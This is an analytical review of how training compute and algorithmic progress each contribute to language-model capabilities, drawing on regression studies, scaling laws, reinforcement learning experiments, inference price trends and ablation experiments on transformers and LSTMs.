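At 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, halving a frontier model's compute sets it back about 2.4 months at the recent rate of progress of 14 points a year. Halving the growth in compute over a decade would leave compute 3.5 orders of magnitude lower and scores about 32 points lower, if the trend held that far. That is the gap between the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-5.4 Pro of March 2026.

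With training compute growing 5× per year, the same slope implies that compute adds 6.4 points a year, a little under half of the recent rise. This estimate fits the previous period less well, because the best models without extended reasoning gained only 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and compute alone would account for all of that. The slope may be lower for frontier models than for Llama models, or the training compute of the best-scoring models may have grown more slowly than 5× per year.

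### Separating compute from developer and release date

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate compute from other advantages with a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance as the log-odds of a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, after correcting for guessing. The regression includes training compute, three release periods and the developer, and the remaining variation is specific to the individual model.

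Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores, the developer for 14% and the release period for about 7%. The other 47% was unexplained. Among 122 models from major developers, compute accounted for 45%. The large unexplained share is unsurprising because the sample includes many modified versions of the same base models, which are listed with the same compute but can have very different scores.

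A factor's share of the variation depends on how much each factor happened to vary, so it does not measure how sensitive capabilities are to that factor. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. If every developer had used the same amount, compute would account for none of the variation, however much it mattered.

The regression's slope is a better measure. Each tenfold rise in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so halving compute would lower a score of 50% to 44%, or a score of 85% to 82%. Among major developers, the slope was 1.10 for models with below-median compute and 0.47 for those above the median. The lower slope for high-compute models suggests diminishing returns, although errors in the compute figures for large models would also reduce the slope.

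Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute drives progress at the frontier, where it accounts for 77% to 88% of the best models' performance. Their breakdown of the rise from Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, to GPT-4.5, which scored 85%, is easier to interpret:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Differences between developers | +0.3 |
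| Differences between individual models | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 |

Compute alone would more than account for the rise, but this result depends heavily on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. That is eight times the figure for Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's records. If GPT-4.5 had used as much compute as Grok 4, the contribution of compute would be 2.2. Also using the lower slope for large models would reduce it to 1.3, about half of the total. Scaling remained the largest source of frontier progress when the researchers excluded all models whose compute figures came from this outside source. Compute therefore probably contributes more than any other factor, but it is much less certain that it explains the whole rise.

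Compute efficiency also differed widely between developers. In this regression, Microsoft was an estimated 61 times as efficient as small developers, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient. Microsoft's figure may be too high because it trained its Phi models partly on text written by other models, and the regression leaves out the compute used to produce that text. Even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

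### Task length if compute growth slows

METR's time horizon, which measures task length, is easier to interpret than points on an index. Whitfill and colleagues model the time horizon Y with two equations:

Y ∝ (A × C)^γ

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and E is the compute spent on experiments. Effective compute is A × C. In the second equation, algorithms improve faster with more compute for experiments and more slowly as the easy ideas run out. When E grows steadily, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiments also take constant shares of total compute, the time horizon and compute grow at proportional rates, as described earlier.

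Their estimate of γ is about 0.45. With algorithms held fixed, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long, and half the compute makes it 27% shorter. If a lab also had half the compute for experiments, its algorithms would eventually fall behind too. The researchers take a value of 0.95 for λ/β from work on OpenAI, which implies that the time horizon would end up about 46% shorter.

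The index gives a similar estimate. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well. Under their conversion, a tenfold rise in compute makes the time horizon 4.2 times as long, or 2.8 times using the slope for Llama 3.1 alone. This estimate is not independent of Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, because they also used Llama 3.1 and inferred many of their time horizons from benchmark scores.

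Two changes to the model show how firm its forecasts of delay are:

- If human researchers also contribute to algorithmic progress, halving the growth of compute slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model.
- If each tenfold rise in compute helps less than the one before, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

The flattening at the top of the data gives some support for diminishing returns, so the shorter delays may be too optimistic. However, the delays would be shorter if AI systems sped up algorithmic research without extra compute, a scenario the model rules out.

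The model also assumes that the time horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. Ho and colleagues found that progress on their scale roughly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. But METR's data also suggest that the time horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to four in 2024. If compute growth didn't speed up as well, the growth rates of compute and the time horizon are not strictly proportional.

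### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Halving compute would matter much more if abilities appeared only above certain thresholds, because a model just below a threshold would lack the ability altogether. Some researchers have reported such "emergent" abilities, where performance is near zero in small models and jumps in larger ones. Others reply that the jumps come from the choice of metric or from testing too few model sizes.

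A metric can make steady improvement in per-token accuracy look like a sudden jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right is 80%, the model answers 11% of questions correctly. At 90% the figure is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%.

Ruan and colleagues used many model families, which let them fill in the gaps between model sizes. They fitted curves to models weaker than Llama 2 7B and used them to predict the scores of stronger models. Several abilities thought to appear suddenly followed a smooth S-shaped curve and were predictable. This is good evidence that those abilities don't emerge discontinuously, but it doesn't cover every ability.

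A smooth curve can still be steep, and a jump that results from the choice of metric can still matter to users, since a program with one wrong line may be useless. Forecasting also remains difficult. Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have reached the steep part of the curve. In practice, whether progress is discontinuous therefore matters less than how early anyone can tell where a steep rise will begin.

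### Reinforcement learning

So far, compute has mostly meant pre-training. Developers now also spend large amounts on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours studying how the results depend on compute. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted this curve:

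R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is its value before training, and A is its ceiling. C is now the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

The effect of halving compute here depends on how far training has gone, whereas under a power law, halving compute always raises the reducible loss by the same percentage. The table uses a steepness of 2 as an illustration.

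| Compute before the cut | Share of the possible gain | Share with half the compute |
|---|---|---|
| C_mid | 50% | 20% |
| 4 × C_mid | 94% | 80% |
| 10 × C_mid | 99% | 96% |

The ceiling depends on the method. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. By their fit, the old method would not have reached 61% with any amount of compute. Many other common techniques mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs ended up worse in long ones, so developers can choose the wrong method if they rely on small experiments.

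The ceiling also depends on the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first released in 2024 and updated since, highlights a comparison from the same experiments in which a larger model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to overtake the 8-billion-parameter model. Pre-training and reinforcement learning compute therefore partly complement each other, so a lab that cuts pre-training may also get less from reinforcement learning.

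Developers have quickly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75% of its pre-training compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

### Longer reasoning at the time of use

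Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer takes about 41 times as much compute as writing the answer alone. This extra compute is needed for every question and isn't counted in training compute.

Two pairs of models in Epoch AI's data indicate how much reasoning raises a model's score on the index. DeepSeek's R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, which was built on the same base model. Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters in July 2025, and the "thinking" version scored 5.7 points higher than the ordinary one. At 9.2 points per tenfold increase in pre-training compute, these gains match those from using four to five times as much compute. They combine the effects of extra training and longer reasoning, which can't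 be separated using these scores.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* reports that allowing longer responses during reinforcement learning slows early gains but raises the performance a model can eventually reach. A lab with little compute might therefore do better with short responses, even though a lab with more compute would benefit from long ones.

Pre-training compute is thus no longer an adequate measure on its own. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute but scored 3 points higher on the index. A contributor to Epoch AI's newsletter notes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute. Halving a lab's pre-training compute would lower its model's score by about 3 points, less than either of the two models above gained from adding reasoning. A lab without reasoning models can make this gain only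 once, but labs can keep increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning and for each answer.

### Compute, data and methods rise together

Denain found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute beyond 10²⁴ FLOP. The figure is 17 points for MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems. Neither figure is a causal effect, because compute, data and algorithms all improved at the same time. Controlling for release date corrects for only part of this, because developers differ even at the same date.

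The estimates within model families are more convincing, but they rely on open models from 2023 and 2024, mostly from one company. Leading developers rarely disclose the compute, data or methods behind their best models, so outsiders can't run the same comparison on them.

Benchmark scores can mislead too, because developers may tune their models to well-known tests. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this in mathematics. Among models from the same developer and period, efficiency differed 186-fold between the 10th and 90th percentiles on MATH Level 5, compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro. Such tuning would make compute look less important for general ability than it is, since a small model could score highly by training on similar problems.

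Ho and colleagues tested for benchmark tuning by comparing benchmarks that leading labs report with those they don't. Measured capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to under three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

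## Statistical estimates of algorithmic progress

Compute explains only part of the improvement in released models, and much of the rest comes from algorithmic progress. Researchers estimate the rate of this progress either by tracking how the minimum training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance changes over time, or by fitting a scaling law that includes the date as a variable.

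Most central estimates of algorithmic progress in language models lie between 3× and 16× a year. If training compute grows 5× a year, algorithms account for about 40% of the growth in effective compute at the 3× rate and over 60% at the 16× rate. A slowdown in compute growth would therefore matter more if the lower rate is right.

### Tracking the least compute for a fixed performance

In the simpler method, researchers choose a threshold, such as the accuracy of a well-known model, and list the later models that reach it. They keep only those that used less compute than every earlier one, then fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time. If the line falls by half an order of magnitude a year, the compute needed to reach the threshold shrinks annually by a factor of about 3.

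Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured algorithmic progress in image recognition in 2020. According to Epoch AI, they re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, fell 44-fold over the seven years to 2019. That is a halving every 16 months, or an efficiency gain of 1.7× a year. They found faster progress in translation, where a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 model with 61 times less compute, a gain of about 4× a year.

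The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends on the error threshold as well as the task. Suppose an old method has an error rate of 20% + 60% × C^(−0.3), and a new one has 10% + 60% × C^(−0.3), where C is compute in arbitrary units. The new method needs about a quarter of the old one's compute to reach 40% error, and 1/39 of it to reach 25%. The old method can't reach 20% with any amount of compute, so the gain at that threshold is infinite. The harder the threshold, the larger the share of progress attributed to algorithms, from very little to nearly all of it. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculated that the choice of threshold can change the estimated pace for image recognition by a factor of about ten.

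Ho and colleagues (2024) checked their main estimate by trying the method on language models. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, compared with 6.9 months for Gopher and 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, an Nvidia model from 2019. These halving times mean that the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.7 to 4.1 a year.

### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a performance threshold by fitting one formula to about a hundred image classifiers at all levels of performance. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, which includes the earlier estimate of 16 months. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that this method in effect averages over thresholds. However, it needs a lot of data and assumes a particular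 scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

Ho and colleagues used the same approach for their 2024 study, which is still the standard reference for language models. They collected results for over 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests, and had enough information to use 231 of them. The models' losses came from three standard test sets: two made from Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The formula takes the size and data terms of the Chinchilla law and makes each shrink by a constant percentage a year:

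L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b set how quickly the two terms shrink. The researchers left out the irreducible loss because they could not estimate it well from their data. Including it hardly changed the estimated rate of progress.

A year of progress has the same effect on loss as multiplying the parameters by e^(a/α) and the tokens by e^(b/β). The gain in effective compute is the product of these two multipliers, because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens.

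| | Exponent for scale | Yearly rate | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | α = 0.068 | a = 0.004 | 1.06× |
| Tokens | β = 0.040 | b = 0.036 | 2.46× |
| Compute | | | 2.6× |

Growth of 2.6× a year halves the compute requirement every 8.7 months. Refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data gave a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

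Nearly all the progress in this table appears in the data term, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this. Neither a nor b differs significantly from zero on its own. Resamples that give a higher value for one tend to give a lower value for the other, so only their combined effect is clear.

The choice of formula made little difference to the central estimate. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. The ten best versions together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. A later recalculation with updated data kept the central estimate but widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year, which corresponds to halving times close to the range of 2 to 22 months given at the start.

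Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies algorithmic gains equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. This total is much less certain than the yearly rate, because errors in the rate compound. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives a 190-fold gain, and 4.5 months gives a 17-million-fold gain. The dataset contains no direct example of even a 10,000-fold saving. Ho and colleagues caution that some improvements may work only at certain scales of compute, so modern methods may not let a tiny model match a huge older one.

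### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounted for 58% of that growth and algorithms for 42%.

Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, among the factors behind it. Each factor's contribution depends on the order in which the factors change. For example, better algorithms might cut perplexity by 30 points in a model with little compute, but by only 10 points after an increase in compute. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders, which gives algorithms 20 points in this example.

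| Models compared | Larger models and datasets | Better algorithms and data quality |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to Gopher | 86% | 14% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Recurrent networks, including the LSTM, were the main type of language model before the transformer. Across all pairs in the study, scaling accounts for roughly 60% to 95% of the improvement.

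Compute contributed more than algorithms mainly because it grew faster, particularly after 2018, when developers began to spend much more on training. Algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have slowed. The researchers let its rate change at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020, and the rate was higher after every one of these dates, though usually only slightly. Erdil and Besiroglu used the same method for image recognition and attributed about 45% of progress to compute, about 45% to algorithms and about 10% to data.

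Like the shares of variation in benchmark scores discussed earlier, these percentages depend on how much each input changed, so they are not sensitivities. The calculation also treats compute and algorithms as separate, although a new algorithm can make it worthwhile to use more compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that switching to the transformer was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, or to nearly two years of algorithmic progress. If the transformer also encouraged developers to scale up, some of the progress that the calculation attributes to scaling was due to the transformer.

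### Later estimates

Later studies measure performance by benchmark scores instead of loss. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) fitted this equation:

M = k ln C + b

M is a model's capability on the common scale, C is its training compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The slope k, estimated from the three Llama families described earlier, averaged 0.168. With k fixed, b is the part of M that compute doesn't explain, and it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

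Because the slope k is in the denominator, a small change in it has a large effect on the estimate. The slope was 0.20 for Llama 2, which gave 4× a year, and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which gave 20× a year. A high estimate of algorithmic progress can therefore partly reflect a low sensitivity to compute, because when capabilities respond weakly to compute, it takes much more compute to match any improvement in algorithms.

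The same progress looks steadier in capability units. At fixed compute, algorithms and data added about 0.3 units a year, or 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units across the families. Estimating the slope k from all models with known compute lowers the result to 2.7× a year. That is probably too low, because k then includes some of the gains from better algorithms and data.

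Whitfill and colleagues estimated about 3.5× a year from the two model families in their study of time horizons.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, returned to tracking the least compute needed to reach a given score. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and thresholds five points apart on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median estimate across the thresholds was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to thresholds with more data was nearly 60× a year.

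Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly developers reach an existing capability with less compute. This differs from how much algorithmic progress improves the best models at a given amount of compute. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know that the result is possible and can train on the leading model's outputs. The catch-up rate is therefore not a reliable basis for estimating how much worse the best models would be if algorithms had improved more slowly.

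Individual thresholds gave very different results, from 2× to 30,000× a year. The 30,000× figure is for a threshold that Grok 3 reached first, about a week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with much less compute. A critic argued in the comments that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which both used a lot of compute for their performance, largely determined the overall result. Scher removed both models and found the same median, though the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. The critic accepted this but still considered the method unreliable because the results varied so much. Even so, their forecasts for the following year were close, with Scher predicting a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match a recent DeepSeek model and the critic predicting about 13-fold.

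Anson Ho reviewed these studies for Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 and gave a best guess of 10× a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's running list of work on the subject, *AI software progress*, had no newer estimate of the annual rate.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Interval | Algorithms' share of growth in effective compute |
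|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss, 2012–2023, pre-training only | about 3× | 1.8× to 6× (95%); 1.5× to 64× with updated data | 40% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon | about 3.5× | 2× to 40× (95%) | 44% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× across model families | 53% |
| Scher, 2025 | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) | 2× to 200× (80%, around Scher's overall guess of 20×) | 63% |
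| Anson Ho, 2026 | Best guess for all training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | 59% |

The last column assumes that training compute grows 5× a year. Over the interval for the 2026 best guess, the share ranges from 30% to 71%, so these studies don't show whether compute or algorithms now contribute more.

The five estimates share much of the same data on training compute and some of the same models, so they are not independent. A simple comparison supports algorithmic progress of several-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored much higher on MMLU than GPT-3, which used about as much training compute. Epoch AI used the relationship between compute and scores in other GPT models to convert this gap into a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

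### Bias from differences between labs

The time-term formula assumes that all labs have equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this can bias the result. Suppose that only data limits performance, and that ε measures how much better a lab's algorithms are than the average for that date. The true relationship is then:

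ln L = ln B − β ln D − b(Y − Y₀) − βε

The researcher can't observe ε, so the fit leaves it out. If labs with better algorithms also use more data, the fit attributes some of the effect of their algorithms to data, and the estimated β is too high. Because datasets have grown over time, the fit then also attributes too much of the improvement over time to data, which makes the estimated b too low. The rate of algorithmic progress is b divided by β, so both errors cause the fit to underestimate it.

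If labs with better algorithms use less data, the bias goes the other way. Both patterns are plausible, because a lab with excellent engineers may have both better algorithms and larger datasets, but a lab whose algorithms already put it ahead may see no reason to pay for more data.

Whitfill simulated losses to measure the size of the effect, using the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between algorithmic quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much labs are assumed to differ.

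Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study overestimated progress. Its β of 0.04 is about a ninth of the 0.37 found in controlled training experiments, where labs' choices can't cause selection bias. If that bias explained the whole gap, the study's estimated growth rate would be nine times too high, and true progress would be about 1.1× a year.

That is an extreme reading, and Whitfill calls the comparison a first pass. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over most of this range, the Kaplan and Hoffmann scaling laws have similar slopes despite their very different exponents. If the shape of the fitted curve explains the low β, it probably makes b too low as well, and much of the error would cancel in the ratio.

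The 2025 benchmark study avoids part of the problem by estimating the effect of compute within model families. The slope then depends on only three families, and the approach doesn't help if a recipe that suits one model size is worse for another. Whitfill recommends experiments that vary compute and algorithms separately, or a natural experiment in which something changed labs' compute without affecting their algorithms.

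### Post-training and distillation

The 2024 study excludes post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pre-training, including reinforcement learning. The later studies use benchmark scores that reflect some of the benefits of post-training, but their compute figures mostly cover pre-training. Scher argues that leaving out most post-training compute makes little difference, because post-training probably took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models. Grok 4 is an exception, and such exceptions matter more as labs expand reinforcement learning.

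In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that the techniques behind early reasoning models improved performance on benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond and MATH by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. That is comparable to the gain from the transformer. The two model pairs discussed earlier suggest a smaller gain on a broader index, equivalent to using four to five times as much compute.

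Reasoning models also use more compute per answer, so some of this gain comes from shifting compute from training to use. Scher considers this acceptable when the question is whether a model can do a dangerous task at all, because even long reasoning is usually cheap compared with what is at stake. For ordinary commercial work, the cost per answer can decide whether a model is worth using, so an estimate that counts only training compute would overstate the improvement.

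Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can hide compute in a similar way. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Synthetic training text raises the same problem.

Scher would still count these savings, since anyone trying to catch up can use existing models. Excluding them makes more sense when measuring frontier progress, and the 2025 benchmark study did so in its main estimate. Including distilled models lowered the estimate only from 6× to about 5× a year. The small difference is reassuring but not conclusive, because labs often don't disclose which models they distilled.

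Benchmark tuning also raises estimates, because it lets newer models reach a given score with less compute without a matching gain in general ability. Loss on ordinary text is less affected by tuning, but it falls when models use longer contexts. Ho and colleagues calculated that the reduction in loss from training on longer passages may have been 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from all algorithmic progress.

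### The falling price of using models

The price of a given level of AI performance has also fallen quickly, but this doesn't measure training efficiency, because prices depend on hardware, competition and model size as well as algorithms. For example, the overtrained model with 7 billion parameters described earlier would take about a tenth as much compute to run as Chinchilla, but no less compute to train.

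Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected model prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated what it cost to run each model on three benchmarks. They compared only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and performance. The price of reaching a given score on science and mathematics questions fell 5× to 10× a year. The estimate for software engineering was similar but less certain, because it used only 19 models.

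To isolate the effect of algorithms, the researchers looked only at models with openly available weights. Any company can run these, so competition keeps profit margins low. After also adjusting for falling hardware prices, they attributed about 3× a year to algorithmic progress.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this figure alongside the 2024 estimate for pre-training and a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the 2024 study measured the compute needed to train a model, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute needed to use one, over a different period.

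In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found a faster price decline of 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents a question.

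As with training compute, how fast the price falls depends on the level of performance. Roodman and Bye found that the price falls by 66% a quarter when a level is new, but by 32% a quarter two years later. One explanation is that companies charge a premium until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of science scores and 1.7 a year for the lowest.

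Some older figures are higher because they use the price per token. Epoch AI estimated that this price fell by 9× to 900× a year, including 40× a year for matching GPT-4 on difficult science questions. The price per token doesn't capture the cost of longer reasoning, since a model can cost less per token but use many more tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues report that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen, while the cost of running the best models has risen by 3× to 18× a year. When they held the cost of running GPQA Diamond constant, scores improved about half as fast. Much of the recent progress on that test therefore came with greater spending on each answer, but estimates of training efficiency count this progress as algorithmic.

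## Experiments on where the efficiency gains come from

Statistical estimates such as the 22,000-fold gain described above measure total algorithmic progress without separating the changes that produced it. To measure one technique's contribution, researchers can remove it from a model and see how much efficiency the model loses. In small models, the techniques researchers have tested account for only a tiny part of the total. The rest may come from a few changes that save much more compute in large models than in small ones, or most of the gain may have come from better training data. These two explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if compute stopped growing.

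### The gain as a function of compute

In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a model, or replace it with an older one, and train the model again with everything else unchanged. If the full model reaches a given loss with 10¹⁷ FLOP and the ablated one needs 2 × 10¹⁷, the component has a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

That figure may hold only at the scale of the experiment, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C). A model trained with the new method and C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as one trained with the old method and C FLOP. One small experiment is enough to measure f if it is the same at every C. If f changes with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and the gain measured in a small experiment can be far from the gain in a frontier model.

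### Tests on a scaled-down GPT-2

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained two small versions of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps each. They tried five techniques, most of which concern attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate each token to earlier ones.

| Technique | Purpose | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
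| Layer normalization | Keeps values inside the network in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode the distance between tokens | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Makes better use of the chip's memory | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the model is in use | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Relates each token to only some earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |

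A gain below 1 means the model needed more compute with the technique than without it. FlashAttention has almost no gain in this table because it saves time rather than operations. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes.

Sanderson and colleagues call the first three techniques compute-independent because they helped at both sizes, and the last two compute-dependent because they did better in the larger model. The measurements only partly support this division. The combined gain of the first three fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size, so it also depended on scale. The larger model's gain figures for the two attention variants also conflict with its losses. With sparse attention, its loss was 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the baseline after the same number of steps, which should give a gain above 1, not 0.96.

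The researchers took their estimates for bigger changes from other papers. They calculated that the transformer needed 20 to 50 times less compute than the best earlier models, using translation results from the paper that introduced it. Their own experiments varied compute by only about a factor of two, which is too little to show how such a gain changes over many orders of magnitude of compute.

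### Combined gains are smaller than the product of the parts

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing values before each layer's main operations instead of after | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer optimizer, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
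| Rotary embeddings instead of the original position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function, instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

Multiplying the efficiency gains from individual changes, the usual way to combine them, gives too high a total. The researchers built a "retro" transformer by undoing four of the changes made since 2017. The product of the individual gains was 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. From an older LSTM network to a modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

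One likely reason is that the parts of a modern model work well together, so replacing one with an older part can do more damage than the older part did in its original setting. The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Curves fitted to many training runs give a figure of 1.33, but comparing individual runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to the product.

The total efficiency gain is about 76-fold after adding better data and other papers' estimates for techniques the researchers didn't test. This is roughly 1/290 of the statistical estimate.

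### Transformers pull ahead as compute grows

To see whether scale could explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, none with more than 29 million parameters, on the same web text. They fitted this curve to each type:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−a)

| Model | A | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
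| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the changes since 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at every scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

This advantage is proportional to C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute and 0.39 comes from the exponents (0.093/0.067 − 1). Every tenfold rise in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

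The researchers then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla proportions of data and model size | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The first two gains grow with compute and together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the right scale for comparing factors that multiply. Most of the 2.6-fold gain in the third row comes from an outside estimate of 2-fold for mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only a few of the network's many sub-networks. The smaller changes that the researchers tested themselves contribute about 1.3-fold.

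The total efficiency gain works out to 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the statistical estimate, and better data or untested techniques could explain the difference.

### The gain from Chinchilla proportions

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7-fold gain rather than measuring it in an experiment. Their calculation assumes that developers first divided their compute as Kaplan and colleagues recommended, and that the Chinchilla formula gives the true loss.

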